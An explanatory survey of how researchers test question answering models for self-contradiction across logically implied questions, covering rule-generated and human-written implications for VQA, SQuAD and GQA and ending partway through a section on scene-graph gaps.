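# Consistency of question answering models across logically implied questions

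## When the answer to one question settles another

A question answering model answers questions about an image or a passage of text. Researchers usually grade such models one question at a time, but questions about the same image are often connected. If a model answers "red" to "What colour is the rose?", the answer to "Is the rose red?" must be "yes", and answering "no" would contradict the first answer. Consistency is the degree to which a model avoids such contradictions.

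The rose example comes from Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), who argued in *Are Red Roses Red?* that tests should penalise a model for contradicting itself. They also showed a real case in which a model with a special component for counting objects correctly answered "1" when asked "How many birds?" about a photograph. It then answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?". The model would get full marks on a test that included only the first question, even though its answers together imply that there are one, two and zero birds.

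Here, "How many birds?" is the source question, which comes first and whose answer implies answers to other questions. "Are there any birds?" is an implied question, one whose answer follows from the source question and its answer. Many papers call this an "entailed question." An implication is the step from a source question and its answer to an implied question and its answer.

### The two datasets

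The bird photograph comes from VQA (visual question answering), the name of both the task of answering questions about images and its best-known dataset. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built the dataset from about 205,000 photographs. They asked paid online workers to write three questions about each photograph that would stump a "smart robot" but that any human could easily answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten gave the same one, and partial credit if one or two did. Nearly nine in ten of the workers' answers are a single word.

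The equivalent dataset for text is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions with answers on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Every answer is a span, a stretch of words copied from the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", taken from a sentence about water vapour that "falls under gravity". Yes/no questions do not suit this format, so an implied question has to ask for a different span. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the paragraph states that Kublai named his eldest son, Zhenjin, as Crown Prince, but that Zhenjin died before him in 1285. A model correctly answered "1285" to "When did Zhenjin die?", but then answered "Kublai" to "Who died in 1285?"

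### From questions to statements

A question and its answer together make a statement, which, unlike the question alone, can be true or false. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, give the example of "Is it winter?" with the answer "yes", which becomes "It is winter". Similarly, "How many birds?" with the answer "1" becomes "There is one bird". Each statement's truth depends on the image, and the ordinary rules of logic determine which statements can be true together.

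Ribeiro and colleagues write a question-answer pair as (*c*, *q*, *a*), where *c* is the context (the image or paragraph), *q* the question and *a* the answer. An implication then has the form

(*c*, *q*, *a*) → (*c*, *q′*, *a′*)

and holds if, whenever *a* is the right answer to *q*, *a′* is the right answer to *q′* in the same context. The context must stay the same, since one red rose settles nothing about the next photograph. But the step should not depend on what else the photograph happens to contain. Someone who has never seen it should be able to work out *a′* from *q* and *a* alone.

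For VQA they distinguish three kinds of implication:

- **Logical equivalence** is an implication that also holds in reverse. "What room is this? bathroom" gives "Is this a bathroom? yes", and the second pair gives back the first.
- **A necessary condition** is something that must be true if the source answer is true. "How many birds? 1" gives "Are there any birds? yes". The reverse fails, because "yes" would fit a photograph of forty birds just as well.
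- **Mutual exclusion** rules out a rival answer. If the room is a bathroom, the answer to "Is this a kitchen?" is "no".

The labels overlap because, in logic, anything that follows from a statement is a necessary condition of it, including the denial of a rival answer. Tascon-Morales and colleagues therefore treat "Is the horse brown? no" as a necessary condition of "What is the color of the horse? white", while Ribeiro and colleagues would call this mutual exclusion. The narrower labels are useful mainly because they sort implied questions by what they ask, which can show where a model fails.

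An implication runs in one direction, so a model violates it only by accepting the first statement and rejecting the one that follows from it. Accepting both, rejecting both, or accepting only the second is consistent with the implication. For example, a model that counts three birds where there is one has not accepted "There is one bird", so it cannot violate an implication that starts from that statement. Its answer, "3", has implications too, but to check them a tester would have to derive new questions from the wrong answer.

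### Paraphrases are a different test

A paraphrase is the same question in other words, so it has the same answer. The answer to "What is the colour of the rose?" is still "red". Researchers were already testing models with paraphrases. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for small rewordings that change a model's prediction without changing the meaning. The dataset in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019) contains three human rephrasings for each of about 40,000 VQA questions.

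An implied question differs in meaning from its source question and often has a different answer. Answering "red" to "What color is the rose?" implies "yes" to "Is the rose red?", and answering "bathroom" to "What room is this?" implies "no" to "Is this a kitchen?" An implied question may also require less information than its source, as "Are there any birds?" does compared with "How many birds are there?"

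The two tests therefore catch different faults. A model might ignore the image and answer "2" whenever it recognises a question about a number. Rewording the question would not expose this, because the answer would stay "2". Asking "Are there 2 birds?" and "Are there 3 birds?" could expose it, because the model would have to handle the number as part of the question. Ribeiro and colleagues regard tests with rephrasings as important but "orthogonal" to their own.

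### What must follow and what probably follows

Implication can be defined strictly or loosely. In formal logic, a statement *p* entails a statement *h* if *h* is true in every possible world in which *p* is true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski note in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) that research on language processing has rarely if ever tested systems directly against this strict definition. It has mostly used a looser one, called textual entailment, from Dagan, Glickman and Magnini's *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (2006), which describes a competition in which programs judged whether one piece of text follows from another. Under the looser definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader, who may draw on common background knowledge, would infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true.

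For example, in one pair from the competition, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesús Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. Dagan and colleagues point out that he could in theory have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994. They still labelled the pair as an entailment because the context suggests he died in 1993.

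People disagree about when the looser notion applies. Two judges in the competition agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later took about 500 pairs from five datasets, asked 50 people to rate each one, and removed unreliable ratings. For some pairs, a statistical model that grouped the remaining ratings into several clusters predicted held-out ratings better than a model with a single average. This suggests that more careful raters would still disagree about some pairs.

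Some implications between questions are strict, while others are only likely. "There is one bird" strictly entails "There are some birds". Tascon-Morales and colleagues also give the example of "Is there snow on the ground?" and "Is it the middle of summer?", where answering "yes" to both looks like a contradiction but would be correct for a photograph of a glacier in July. They treat the statement that a pizza is vegetarian as equivalent to the statement that it has no meat on it, but this fails for a pizza with anchovies if fish is not counted as meat. Even mutual exclusion can depend on an unstated assumption, since a blue couch can also be orange if it has more than one colour. If the implication is strict, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. If it is only likely, the conflict is evidence of an error, and the tester has to allow for exceptions.

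### Several meanings of "consistency"

"Consistency" has no settled meaning in research on language models. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the work on text-only models and found that researchers tend to write a definition to suit their own study, use a very broad one, or give none. Some studies compare a model's answers to similar prompts, while others run the same prompt several times to test how stable a single answer is.

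In *BECEL*, a benchmark for language models, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) separate semantic consistency (making the same decision on texts with the same meaning), logical consistency (making decisions without logical contradiction) and factual consistency (not contradicting common facts or the given context). They classify the 2019 work on implied questions under semantic consistency. This fits their own definition awkwardly, since "How many birds?" and "Are there any birds?" do not mean the same thing, and logical consistency seems a better category for it.

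The closest match in the more recent literature is the "implication consistency" that Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*. In their example, a model violates it by answering "true" to "This material is iron" but "false" to "This material is metal". They also describe negation consistency, which forbids accepting both a statement and its denial, and transitivity consistency, which concerns chains of statements. Macaw, a question answering model, violated transitivity consistency when it answered "yes" to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but "no" to "Does a magpie have wings?". These examples rest on general knowledge about the world, whereas implied questions about an image or a passage start from the model's answer about that particular image or passage.

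From here on, consistency means the degree to which a model's answers to related questions about the same image or passage do not contradict each other. Papers measure consistency with different formulas, so a score means little unless the reader knows which formula the paper used.

### Consistent and wrong

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, with each question judged alone. A model that answers every question correctly is also consistent, because two contradictory answers cannot both be right. But two consistent answers can both be wrong. For example, a model shown a photograph of a red rose may answer "white" to "What colour is the rose?" and "no" to "Is the rose red?". Novikova and colleagues note that language models in general can be internally consistent but factually incorrect.

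Models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with ten made-up examples, each in two versions with the same correct answer. A model gets eight of the ten right in each version, so its accuracy is 80% both times. But its two errors in the first version fall on different examples from its two errors in the second, so it gives conflicting answers on four of the ten examples, and its inconsistency is 40%. If it had failed on the same two examples both times, its accuracy would still be 80% and its inconsistency would be zero. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to compare the two answers to each example.

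### Why accuracy looked suspect in 2019

By 2019 there were good reasons to doubt what high accuracy meant. The best-known figures, from *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016), are for the original VQA dataset. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image, gave 87% accuracy. Such regularities, which let a model guess without using the image or passage, are called language priors.

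Part of the cause was that the workers who wrote the questions could see the photograph, and people tend to ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only when there is one. Models learned the resulting patterns. A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on the original data, compared with 60.4% for the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which also used the image.

Goyal and colleagues responded with a balanced version of the dataset, VQA v2.0. They asked workers to find, for each question, a similar image with a different answer, which was possible for about 78% of questions. The competition winner had been trained on the old data, and its score fell to 54.2% on the new data. A year later, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced further versions of the data in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

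Reading comprehension had a similar problem. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, considered the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?". A model can answer it by picking the date closest to the church's name, without understanding the passage. A fairly simple model built around this heuristic was competitive with much more complicated ones on SQuAD.

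Balanced data makes guessing less successful, but each answer is still scored separately. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed implied questions to fill that gap. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, by Ray, Sikka and colleagues, raised the same concern, using a balloon as its example instead of a rose. A model that guesses "tennis" from the words "What sport is" gets credit whenever the guess is right. It then has to answer "Is this tennis?" and "Is this baseball?", where that guess doesn't directly help. A model that habitually answers "yes" would still get the tennis question right, so a test of consistency also needs implied questions whose correct answer is "no".

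## Generating implied questions by rule from VQA and SQuAD

A test of consistency needs many implied questions, each with an answer that follows from the source question and its answer. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that generates them from the questions in VQA and SQuAD. The program uses only a question and its correct answer, not the image or passage, which fits their definition of an implication. It therefore cannot check its output against the image or passage, and this causes some of its errors.

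The program by Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) applies hand-written grammar rules, as Heilman and Smith's program did in 2010. The earlier program turns a sentence from a text into a question by simplifying its clauses, splitting the verb ("died" into "did die"), swapping the subject with the auxiliary verb and moving the question word to the front. *AnswerQuest* (2021), a system that generates questions and answers from documents, also draws on it. Ribeiro and colleagues start from a question and an answer, so their program has to build the sentence first.

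### Yes/no questions about images

Every implied question for VQA is a yes/no question. To make one, a program first runs a dependency parser, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. In "Who painted the wall?", the parser labels "painted" as the root (here the main verb), "who" as its subject and "the wall" as its object. If the answer is "man", the program can replace "who" with "the man" to get the statement "The man painted the wall".

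The next step turns the statement into a question, usually by moving an auxiliary verb or a form of "be" in front of the subject. "This is a bathroom" becomes "Is this a bathroom?". "The man painted the wall" has no such verb, so the program adds "did" to produce "Did the man paint the wall?". The answer is "yes" because the source answer is correct. These questions make up the logical equivalence category.

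Most VQA answers are single words without an article, so inserting them directly would produce questions like "Is this bathroom?". To smooth the wording, Ribeiro and colleagues used a 4-gram language model, which estimates the probability of each word from the three words before it, based on counts in a large body of text. The probability of a whole question is then roughly

*P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) ≈ ∏ *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*ᵢ₋₃, *w*ᵢ₋₂, *w*ᵢ₋₁).

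The program adds "a" to "Is this bathroom" because "Is this a bathroom" is a more common sequence. The same step probably added the missing words when the question "Where is the fork?" and its answer "left of plate" became "Is the fork on the left of the plate?".

Separate heuristics generate questions about necessary conditions. If the source question begins "How many" and the answer is a number, the program generates a question about whether there are any of the things being counted. If the answer is a noun, the new question is whether that thing is in the picture, so "What are the men sitting on? bench" gives "Is there a bench in the picture? yes". The program can also drop a detail from a yes/no question, so "Is this a Christian home? yes" gives "Is this a home? yes". Dropping an adjective can produce a wrong answer because some adjectives cancel the noun they describe; for example, a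 toy car is arguably not a car.

For mutual exclusion, the program finds a plausible wrong answer using WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. WordNet lists antonyms and links each word to more general terms (hypernyms) and more specific ones (hyponyms). The program goes up from the correct answer to a more general term, then down to a different specific one. For example, it goes from "bathroom" to "room" to "kitchen", which gives the implied question "Is this a kitchen?" with the answer "no".

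The rule for numbers is simpler. The program adds one to the answer, so "How many birds? 1" gives "Are there 2 birds? no". Adding is safer than subtracting because if a photograph shows three birds, someone could reasonably answer "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?", since there are at least two, but nobody should answer "yes" to "Are there 4 birds?".

The table below shows what the program produced from two VQA questions, "What color is the couch? blue" and "How many toppings are on this pizza? 2". Coverage is the share of VQA questions for which the program could generate an implication of that type.

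| Type | Coverage | From the couch question | From the pizza question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | 56.8% | Is the couch blue? yes | Are 2 toppings on this pizza? yes |
| Necessary condition | 50.2% | Is there anything blue in the picture? yes | Are any toppings on this pizza? yes |
| Mutual exclusion | 34.6% | Is the couch orange? no | Are 3 toppings on this pizza? no |
| Any type | 67.3% | | |

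About a third of VQA questions therefore have no implied question in this set, so the test can't detect whether a model contradicts itself on them. Most of the answers are also likely to be "yes", because equivalences and necessary conditions nearly always have that answer and only mutual exclusion reliably produces a "no". If the program made one question of each type wherever it could, about three-quarters of the answers would be "yes". The random sample in the paper's appendix fits this estimate, with "yes" as the answer to 16 of the 21 implications from ten VQA questions. A model that always answered "yes" would do well overall but fail every mutual exclusion question, so it makes sense to look at the three types separately.

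### From one span to another in SQuAD

SQuAD answers are spans of the paragraph, so an implied question can't be a yes/no question. It has to ask for a different part of the statement formed by combining the source question and its answer.

Given the question "When did Zhenjin die?" and the answer "1285", the program first turns the pair into the declarative sentence "Zhenjin died in 1285" by removing "did", changing "die" to "died" and adding the preposition "in". A dependency parser then labels "died" as the root, "Zhenjin" as its subject and "in 1285" as a prepositional phrase. The program replaces the subject with a question word to form the new question "Who died in 1285?", whose answer is "Zhenjin".

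To choose the question word, the program uses a named entity tagger, which labels names as people, places, dates and so on, together with some heuristics. A phrase made of "in" and a date calls for "when", for example, and "in" followed by a place calls for "where". The program can take out four kinds of phrase:

| Phrase taken out | Coverage | Source question and answer | Statement | Implied question and answer |
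|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 29.3% | When did Zhenjin die? 1285 | Zhenjin died in 1285 | Who died in 1285? Zhenjin |
| Direct object | 10.0% | When did Denmark join the EU? 1972 | Denmark joined the EU in 1972 | What did Denmark join in 1972? the EU |
| Adjectival modifier | 29.7% | When did the Chinese famine begin? 1331 | The Chinese famine began in 1331 | Which famine began in 1331? Chinese |
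| Prepositional phrase | 46.1% | Who received a bid in 1915? Edison | Edison received a bid in 1915 | When did Edison receive a bid? 1915 |

An adjectival modifier is an adjective attached to a noun, like "Chinese" in "the Chinese famine". Together the four kinds cover 73.2% of SQuAD questions. Subjects are the easiest to replace because the question word can stay where the subject was. When the question word replaces a direct object, it has to move to the front, and the verb then needs "did".

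The implied questions depend heavily on the declarative sentence, which Ribeiro and colleagues produced with QA2D, a system from Demszky, Guu and Liang's *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018). Demszky and colleagues built QA2D to make training data for programs that judge whether one text follows from another. It had two automatic versions, a set of rules and a neural network trained on sentences that people had written. Ribeiro and colleagues do not say which one they used. It was probably the rules, since the *DART* paper (2020), which presents a dataset that also relied on QA2D, reports that the code for the neural version was not public.

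Converting questions and answers into statements is difficult. Demszky and colleagues compared the statements that the rules and the neural network produced for SQuAD questions with sentences that people wrote from the same questions and answers. The rules matched a human version exactly 45% of the time and the neural network 53%. A mismatch is not always an error, because the same fact can be worded well in several ways, but some were clear errors. For example, the rules turned "When was Madonna born?" into a statement that she was born "in August 16, 1958", and a question generated from that statement would have the same wrong preposition. About a tenth of the rules' mistakes came from the parser or the part-of-speech tagger. A common one was labeling a verb as a noun in questions like "When did the war end?", which has the same form as "When did Zhenjin die?".

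*Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) describes newer, neural QA2D models that struggled with long or complicated questions and often left the answer out of the sentence. Appending the missing answer to the end was enough for that paper's purposes, but the omission would be more harmful when generating implied questions. If the sentence were only "Zhenjin died", the implied question would be "Who died?", which has two answers in the Kublai passage.

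### Two checks by crowd workers

Ribeiro and colleagues set three conditions for their implied questions. Each question must be well formed, its answer must be correct, and the answer must follow from the source question and answer. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk test the first two conditions together and the third separately.

For the first check, they randomly drew 100 generated implications and 100 original questions from each dataset. Five workers rated each question's grammar and naturalness from 1 to 5, using scales from Demszky and colleagues, and judged whether the answer was correct given the image or passage. The generated and original questions had almost the same average scores on all three measures.

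This is a better result than the quality of the QA2D sentences would suggest. When Demszky and colleagues had workers rate sentences for grammar, the rule-generated sentences averaged 3.8 and the human-written ones 4.6. One possible reason is that their workers saw the human, rule-based and neural versions of the same sentence together, which makes small faults easier to notice. Another is that the original questions were not very well written. One VQA question in the published sample is "What kind of headwater is the man on the left wearing?", presumably meaning headwear. The generated version, "Is the man on the left wearing a headband?", replaces the misspelt phrase and reads better.

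The second check tested whether the implied answers follow from the source answers. Workers saw the source question and its answer but no image or passage. They had to assume that the answer was correct and use it to answer the implied question, or abstain if they did not have enough information. As controls, they also got other questions from the dataset about the same image or passage. For instance, after reading "How many zebras are there? 4", a worker should be able to answer "Are there any zebras?" but can only guess at "Is this scene taken in the wild?". Five workers saw each of the 100 implied questions and 100 controls, and the majority answer counted.

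| | Implied questions, VQA | Controls, VQA | Implied questions, SQuAD | Controls, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers gave an answer | 99% | 13% | 95% | 4% |
| Correct, of those answered | 97% | 77% | 97% | 50% |

Workers correctly answered about 96% of all implied questions for VQA and 92% for SQuAD (the product of the two rows). The accuracy figures for the controls are based on very few questions, about 13 for VQA and 4 for SQuAD, so the 50% for SQuAD means two right answers out of four. The important contrast is in the first row, where workers nearly always thought that the source pair settled the implied question but rarely thought so for the controls.

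For VQA this is good evidence that the implications are valid. For SQuAD there is a gap in it.

### When a passage has more than one right answer

"Zhenjin died in 1285" does not rule out that someone else died in 1285 too. It does answer "Did Zhenjin die in 1285?", but the SQuAD format does not allow yes/no questions. "Zhenjin" is the only right answer to "Who died in 1285?" if the passage names nobody else who died that year. Similar conditions apply to the other question types. "When did Edison receive a bid?" has one answer only if the passage mentions one bid, and "What did Denmark join in 1972?" has one answer only if Denmark joined one thing that year.

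Philosophers of language call this kind of assumption a presupposition. A question presupposes a statement if it can have a true answer only when that statement is true. Cross and Roelofsen (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, give the example of "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", which presupposes that there was exactly one. "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" doesn't presuppose that exactly one person is coming. If both Paul and Nina are coming, some theories count "Paul is coming" as an answer, while another accepts only the exhaustive answer, which names both and excludes everyone else. Each generated SQuAD question has one expected answer, as if all such questions had a single correct answer like the one about the president.

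In one published example, the generated question has more than one reasonable answer. The source question is "Which company did Tesla work for in 1881?", and the answer is the Budapest Telephone Exchange. The program generated "Who worked for the Budapest Telephone Exchange in 1881?", with the answer "Tesla". But according to the passage, Tesla moved to Budapest that year to work there under Ferenc Puskás. A model that answered "Ferenc Puskás" would not contradict its answer to the source question, but the test would still record an inconsistency.

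Neither crowd check was likely to catch this. In the first, workers had the passage but judged only whether "Tesla" was a correct answer, which it is, and not whether another answer would also be correct. In the second, workers did not have the passage, and the source question names only one person, so they would naturally answer "Tesla". The 97% therefore shows that people can recover the expected answer from the source pair, but not that it is the only correct answer.

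The original SQuAD questions have the same problem, even though their writers could see the passage and choose words that picked out one answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 SQuAD questions by hand and put 6.1% in a category for questions that had no unique answer or whose official answer they disagreed with. The generator doesn't have access to the passage, so its rate could well be higher, but it helps that the generator keeps most of the detail in the source question. In one passage, Reuben Townroe designed both some mosaic panels and the plaster work in a library. "What did Reuben Townroe design?" would have two answers, but the generated question includes "in the Art Library", which leaves only the plaster work.

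The problem mostly doesn't arise in VQA because a yes/no question names the thing it asks about. If a cross is on top of a clock tower, the answer to "Is the cross on the top of the clock tower?" is "yes" even if a weathervane is up there too. Uniqueness matters only for the claim that this question is equivalent to "What is on the top of the clock tower?", because a "yes" does not show that "cross" is the only right answer. Some of the equivalences are therefore only one-way implications, but this doesn't affect the results because the test never infers the original answer from the "yes".

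### Errors in the generated questions

The random samples in the appendix also contain obvious mistakes. The third implied question for the clock tower example was "Is the area on the top of the clock tower? no". WordNet apparently supplied "area" as an alternative to "cross", and the grammar rules turned it into a question with no clear meaning. A question about what a building is made of, with the answer "brick", led to "Is there a brick in the picture? yes", because the heuristic treats the name of a material as a countable object. The same wording gives "Is there a tennis in the picture?" for an answer like "tennis".

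Two answers treated as mutually exclusive can also both be true, as with a couch that is both blue and orange. WordNet does not record whether two words under the same general term can apply to the same thing. The program used the answer "brick" to generate a question about stone with the answer "no", but a building can be made of both.

Counts of zero need separate handling. If the answer to "How many birds?" is "0", the answer to "Are there any birds?" must be "no", so a rule that always expects "yes" would count a model as inconsistent for answering both questions correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this heuristic without mentioning zero.

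In the SQuAD sample, most of the awkwardly worded questions are about adjectives and prepositional phrases. One question has the Mongol garrison families earning money "by the harvests of their which tenants?", with the answer "Chinese". Another asks how school fees "compare to those at which schools by much higher?", with the answer "other". A reader can work out what these questions mean, but nobody would word them this way. If a model fails on one of them, the cause may be the strange wording rather than a conflict between its answers.

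Dua, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2019) later gave a rough idea of how common such errors are. In *ORB*, they built a benchmark from several reading comprehension datasets and added questions made with the SQuAD rules of Ribeiro and colleagues. (Singh worked on both projects.) They read 50 generated questions from each dataset and counted a question as good if it was understandable, made sense and had the correct answer. For SQuAD, 47 of the 50 were good. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 84% to 98%.

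The rules did about as well on news articles and film plots, with 47 good questions out of 50 for each. They did much worse on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting, comparing or adding up facts from a paragraph. Only 36 of 50 were good, and Dua and colleagues left DROP's implied questions out of the benchmark. They do not explain the low figure, but repeated events may be part of the reason. One of their DROP examples comes from a report of a football match in which the same player kicks several field goals. In such a passage, a question about who kicked what, or when, can easily have more than one answer.

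Dua and colleagues also generated far fewer questions, with 875 from SQuAD, whose development set (the part researchers use for testing during development) has 10,570. They describe only one transformation, which moves the answer into the sentence so that the new question asks for another part of it, as in "Who died in 1285?". Their check therefore provides little evidence about the adjective questions, which had some of the worst wording in the original sample.

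### Implied questions that people wrote

Another limitation of generated questions is that they follow a small number of patterns. A model could learn to handle "Is there a ... in the picture?" without becoming more consistent in general. To test whether results carry over to other wordings, researchers need implied questions that did not come from the rules.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected a set of implied questions from crowd workers, mainly to test models that they had retrained on generated implications. They showed the workers a question and its answer without the image or passage and asked for new questions and answers that would follow in any context. For VQA, the new answer had to be "yes" or "no". For SQuAD, the researchers discarded every new question whose answer did not appear in the paragraph, since a model could not have selected that answer. This left 3,277 implications for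 VQA and 1,027 for SQuAD.

Some of these resemble the program's output, but the workers also used patterns that the rules lack. They wrote questions with negations, spelled numbers out as words ("one" instead of "1") and made comparisons with "more" and "less". Other questions relied on common sense. From "What type of buses are these? double decker", one worker derived "Do the buses have 2 levels? yes". No grammatical rule would produce this question, because it depends on knowing what a double decker is. The workers' questions are more varied but less controlled, since the workers judged the implications themselves and the paper reports no separate check of them like the one for the generated questions.

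The larger human-written set is VQA-Implications, from *IQ-VQA* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2020). Annotators wrote its roughly 30,000 implied questions based on the validation split of VQA v2.0, the balanced version of the dataset. Goel and colleagues kept the three types from the 2019 paper and credit three annotators from the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi.

Of the two human-written sets, VQA-Implications is about ten times as large, but its small group of annotators may have habits that a model can learn. The crowdsourced set covers a wider range of reasoning.

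### Language models in place of grammar rules

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.1, to rewrite open questions as yes/no questions. Their paper, *Tinted Frames*, tests whether vision-language models answer differently when the same question comes in another format. They gave GPT-5.1 each question with its correct answer and asked it to write a question whose answer is either "yes" or "no". For a "no", GPT-5.1 had to replace the correct answer with a clearly wrong one and should keep asking about the same object.

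This removes the need for a parser, a word database and a separate step to fix the articles. The only automatic filtering that Fan and colleagues report removed outputs in the wrong file format. In a sample of 100 conversions from open to yes/no questions, human raters judged 96.5% of the answers correct. The raters also checked for an error that grammar rules are less likely to make, which is changing the object the question is about, such as turning "What color is the cake?" into "Is the candy purple?". The object stayed the same in 96.9% of cases.

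These figures are close to those from 2019, although the checks were different. Fan and colleagues did not test whether people could answer the new question from the source pair alone, so a question could pass just because its answer was true of the image. They also instructed GPT-5.1 to avoid "near-miss" alternatives, which makes wrong labels less likely but the "no" questions easier. For example, "Are there 2 birds?" is a near miss for a photograph of one bird, and such questions were among the hardest for the 2019 models.

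## Computing implied questions from scene graphs in GQA

The rules that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote for VQA and SQuAD depend on a parser and provide no way to check their output against the image or passage. In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) avoided both problems by generating the source questions as well as the implied ones. Their dataset, also called GQA, has about 22.7 million questions on 113,018 photographs. Software built every question from a structured description of its photograph, so it can also calculate which questions imply which others.

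### From a photograph to a question

GQA describes each photograph with a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An apple might have the attribute "red" and the relation "on" to a table. The graphs come from Visual Genome, an earlier dataset in which people annotated photographs in their own words. Hudson and Manning merged synonyms, fixed typos and arrived at a vocabulary of 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They sorted this vocabulary into a hierarchy, in which an apple is a kind of fruit. They also added the relations "left" and "right" automatically, using the positions of the objects.

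The software generates each question by filling in one of 524 patterns, such as "What color is [object]?" Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of the patterns by hand and derived the other 274 from VQA questions. A gap in a pattern can hold a long description, such as "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", so even a short pattern can produce a question that takes several steps to answer. For a question with the answer "no", the software inserts a plausible but false detail, as in "Is the apple green?" for a red apple. A hand-made list excludes details that are too close to the truth, such as pink for an orange object.

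Many of these questions would be easy to guess. Most tables, for example, are wooden. Hudson and Manning therefore grouped the questions by subject and removed many of those with the most common answers. "Wood" can still be the most common answer about tables, but by a smaller margin. They also removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix of question types, which left a balanced set of 1.7 million questions.

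### Questions as programs

Each question has a functional program, a chain of operations that finds the answer in the scene graph. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program is

select: table → filter: white → relate(subject, on): apple → query: color

This program starts with the tables, keeps the white one, finds the apple on it and returns the apple's colour. "Subject" means that the apple is the subject of the relation, so the apple is on the table and not the other way round.

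Changing the last operation gives a different question about the same apple. The supplement by Hudson and Manning lists 23 types of question, each with a template for its program. If the answer to "What color is the apple?" is "red", that settles questions of at least three other types:

| Type | Last operation | Implied question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verify an attribute | verify color: red | Is the apple red? yes |
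| Verify an attribute | verify color: green | Is the apple green? no |
| Choose an attribute | choose color: green or red | Is the apple green or red? red |
| Existence | exist | Is there an apple in the picture? yes |

Hudson and Manning defined direct entailment relations between types of program and then applied them repeatedly. If *D*(*q*, *a*) is the set of question-answer pairs that follow from (*q*, *a*) in one step, the procedure amounts to

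*E*₁ = *D*(*q*, *a*)

*E*ₙ₊₁ = *E*ₙ ∪ all pairs in *D*(*q′*, *a′*) for each (*q′*, *a′*) in *E*ₙ

and it stops when a round adds nothing new. For example, "What color is the apple on the white table? red" gives "Is the apple on the white table red? yes". That in turn gives "Is there a red apple on the white table? yes", and then "Is there a red fruit on the white table? yes". No single rule has to connect the question about colour with the one about fruit.

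A diagram in the supplement shows the logical relations between the types. Its caption gives the example that if X is above Y, then Y is below X, and X is not below Y. In the terms used for VQA, "Y is below X" is a logical equivalence and "X is not below Y" comes from mutual exclusion.

The dataset stores the results, so a tester doesn't have to run the rules again. In a sample entry on Stanford's download page for GQA, the question "Is there a red apple on the table?" has a list of three entailed questions and a list of two equivalent ones, both of which are also in the entailed list. For each question a model answers correctly, the GQA consistency metric uses the entailed list to check the model's answers to the implied questions.

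### The apple and the plate

Hudson and Manning illustrate the method with the question "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" and the answer "yes". They give three implied questions, each of which also drops a detail such as the colour of the plate:

| Implied question | Answer | Rule | What has to be unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the plate to the right of the apple? | yes | Reverse left and right | The apple and the plate |
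| Is there a red fruit to the left of the plate? | yes | Widen "apple" to "fruit" | The plate |
| What is the white thing to the right of the apple? | plate | Reverse left and right, then turn the relation into an open question | The apple, and the white thing to its right |

A yes to the original question implies a yes to the question about fruit, but not vice versa, because a red fruit to the left of the plate could also be a strawberry. The question that reverses the spatial relation would be equivalent to the original if it kept the colours.

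The last column matters because the source answer guarantees nothing in it except that there is one white plate, which the phrase "the white plate" presupposes. Suppose the photograph also shows a green apple on the other side of the plate. The source answer is still "yes", but "the apple" could mean either one. If there is also a white napkin next to the plate, "What is the white thing to the right of the apple?" has two right answers. The SQuAD question "Who died in 1285?" has the same weakness, but GQA includes a description of the image that can be used to check for it.

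GQA also relies on the scene graph to identify objects. Its programs refer to objects by number, so two questions can use different names for the same object. In an example from Jing, Jia and colleagues (2022), *Maintaining Reasoning Consistency in Compositional Visual Question Answering*, the source question is whether a certain vehicle and a certain van are both white, and the answer is "yes". One of the implied questions is "Is that trailer white or blue?" The vehicle is apparently the trailer, but nobody could work that out from the source question, so this is not an implication in the sense that Ribeiro and colleagues use. A model that answers "blue" is wrong about the photograph, but it may not have contradicted itself, since it may have failed to recognise the vehicle as a trailer.

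### Confirming that an object is absent or unique

Annotators don't list everything in a photograph. If a scene graph has no dog in it, there may still be a dog in the photograph, and "no" would then be the wrong answer to "Is there a dog?" Similarly, if the annotators missed a second apple, a question about "the apple" could be ambiguous.

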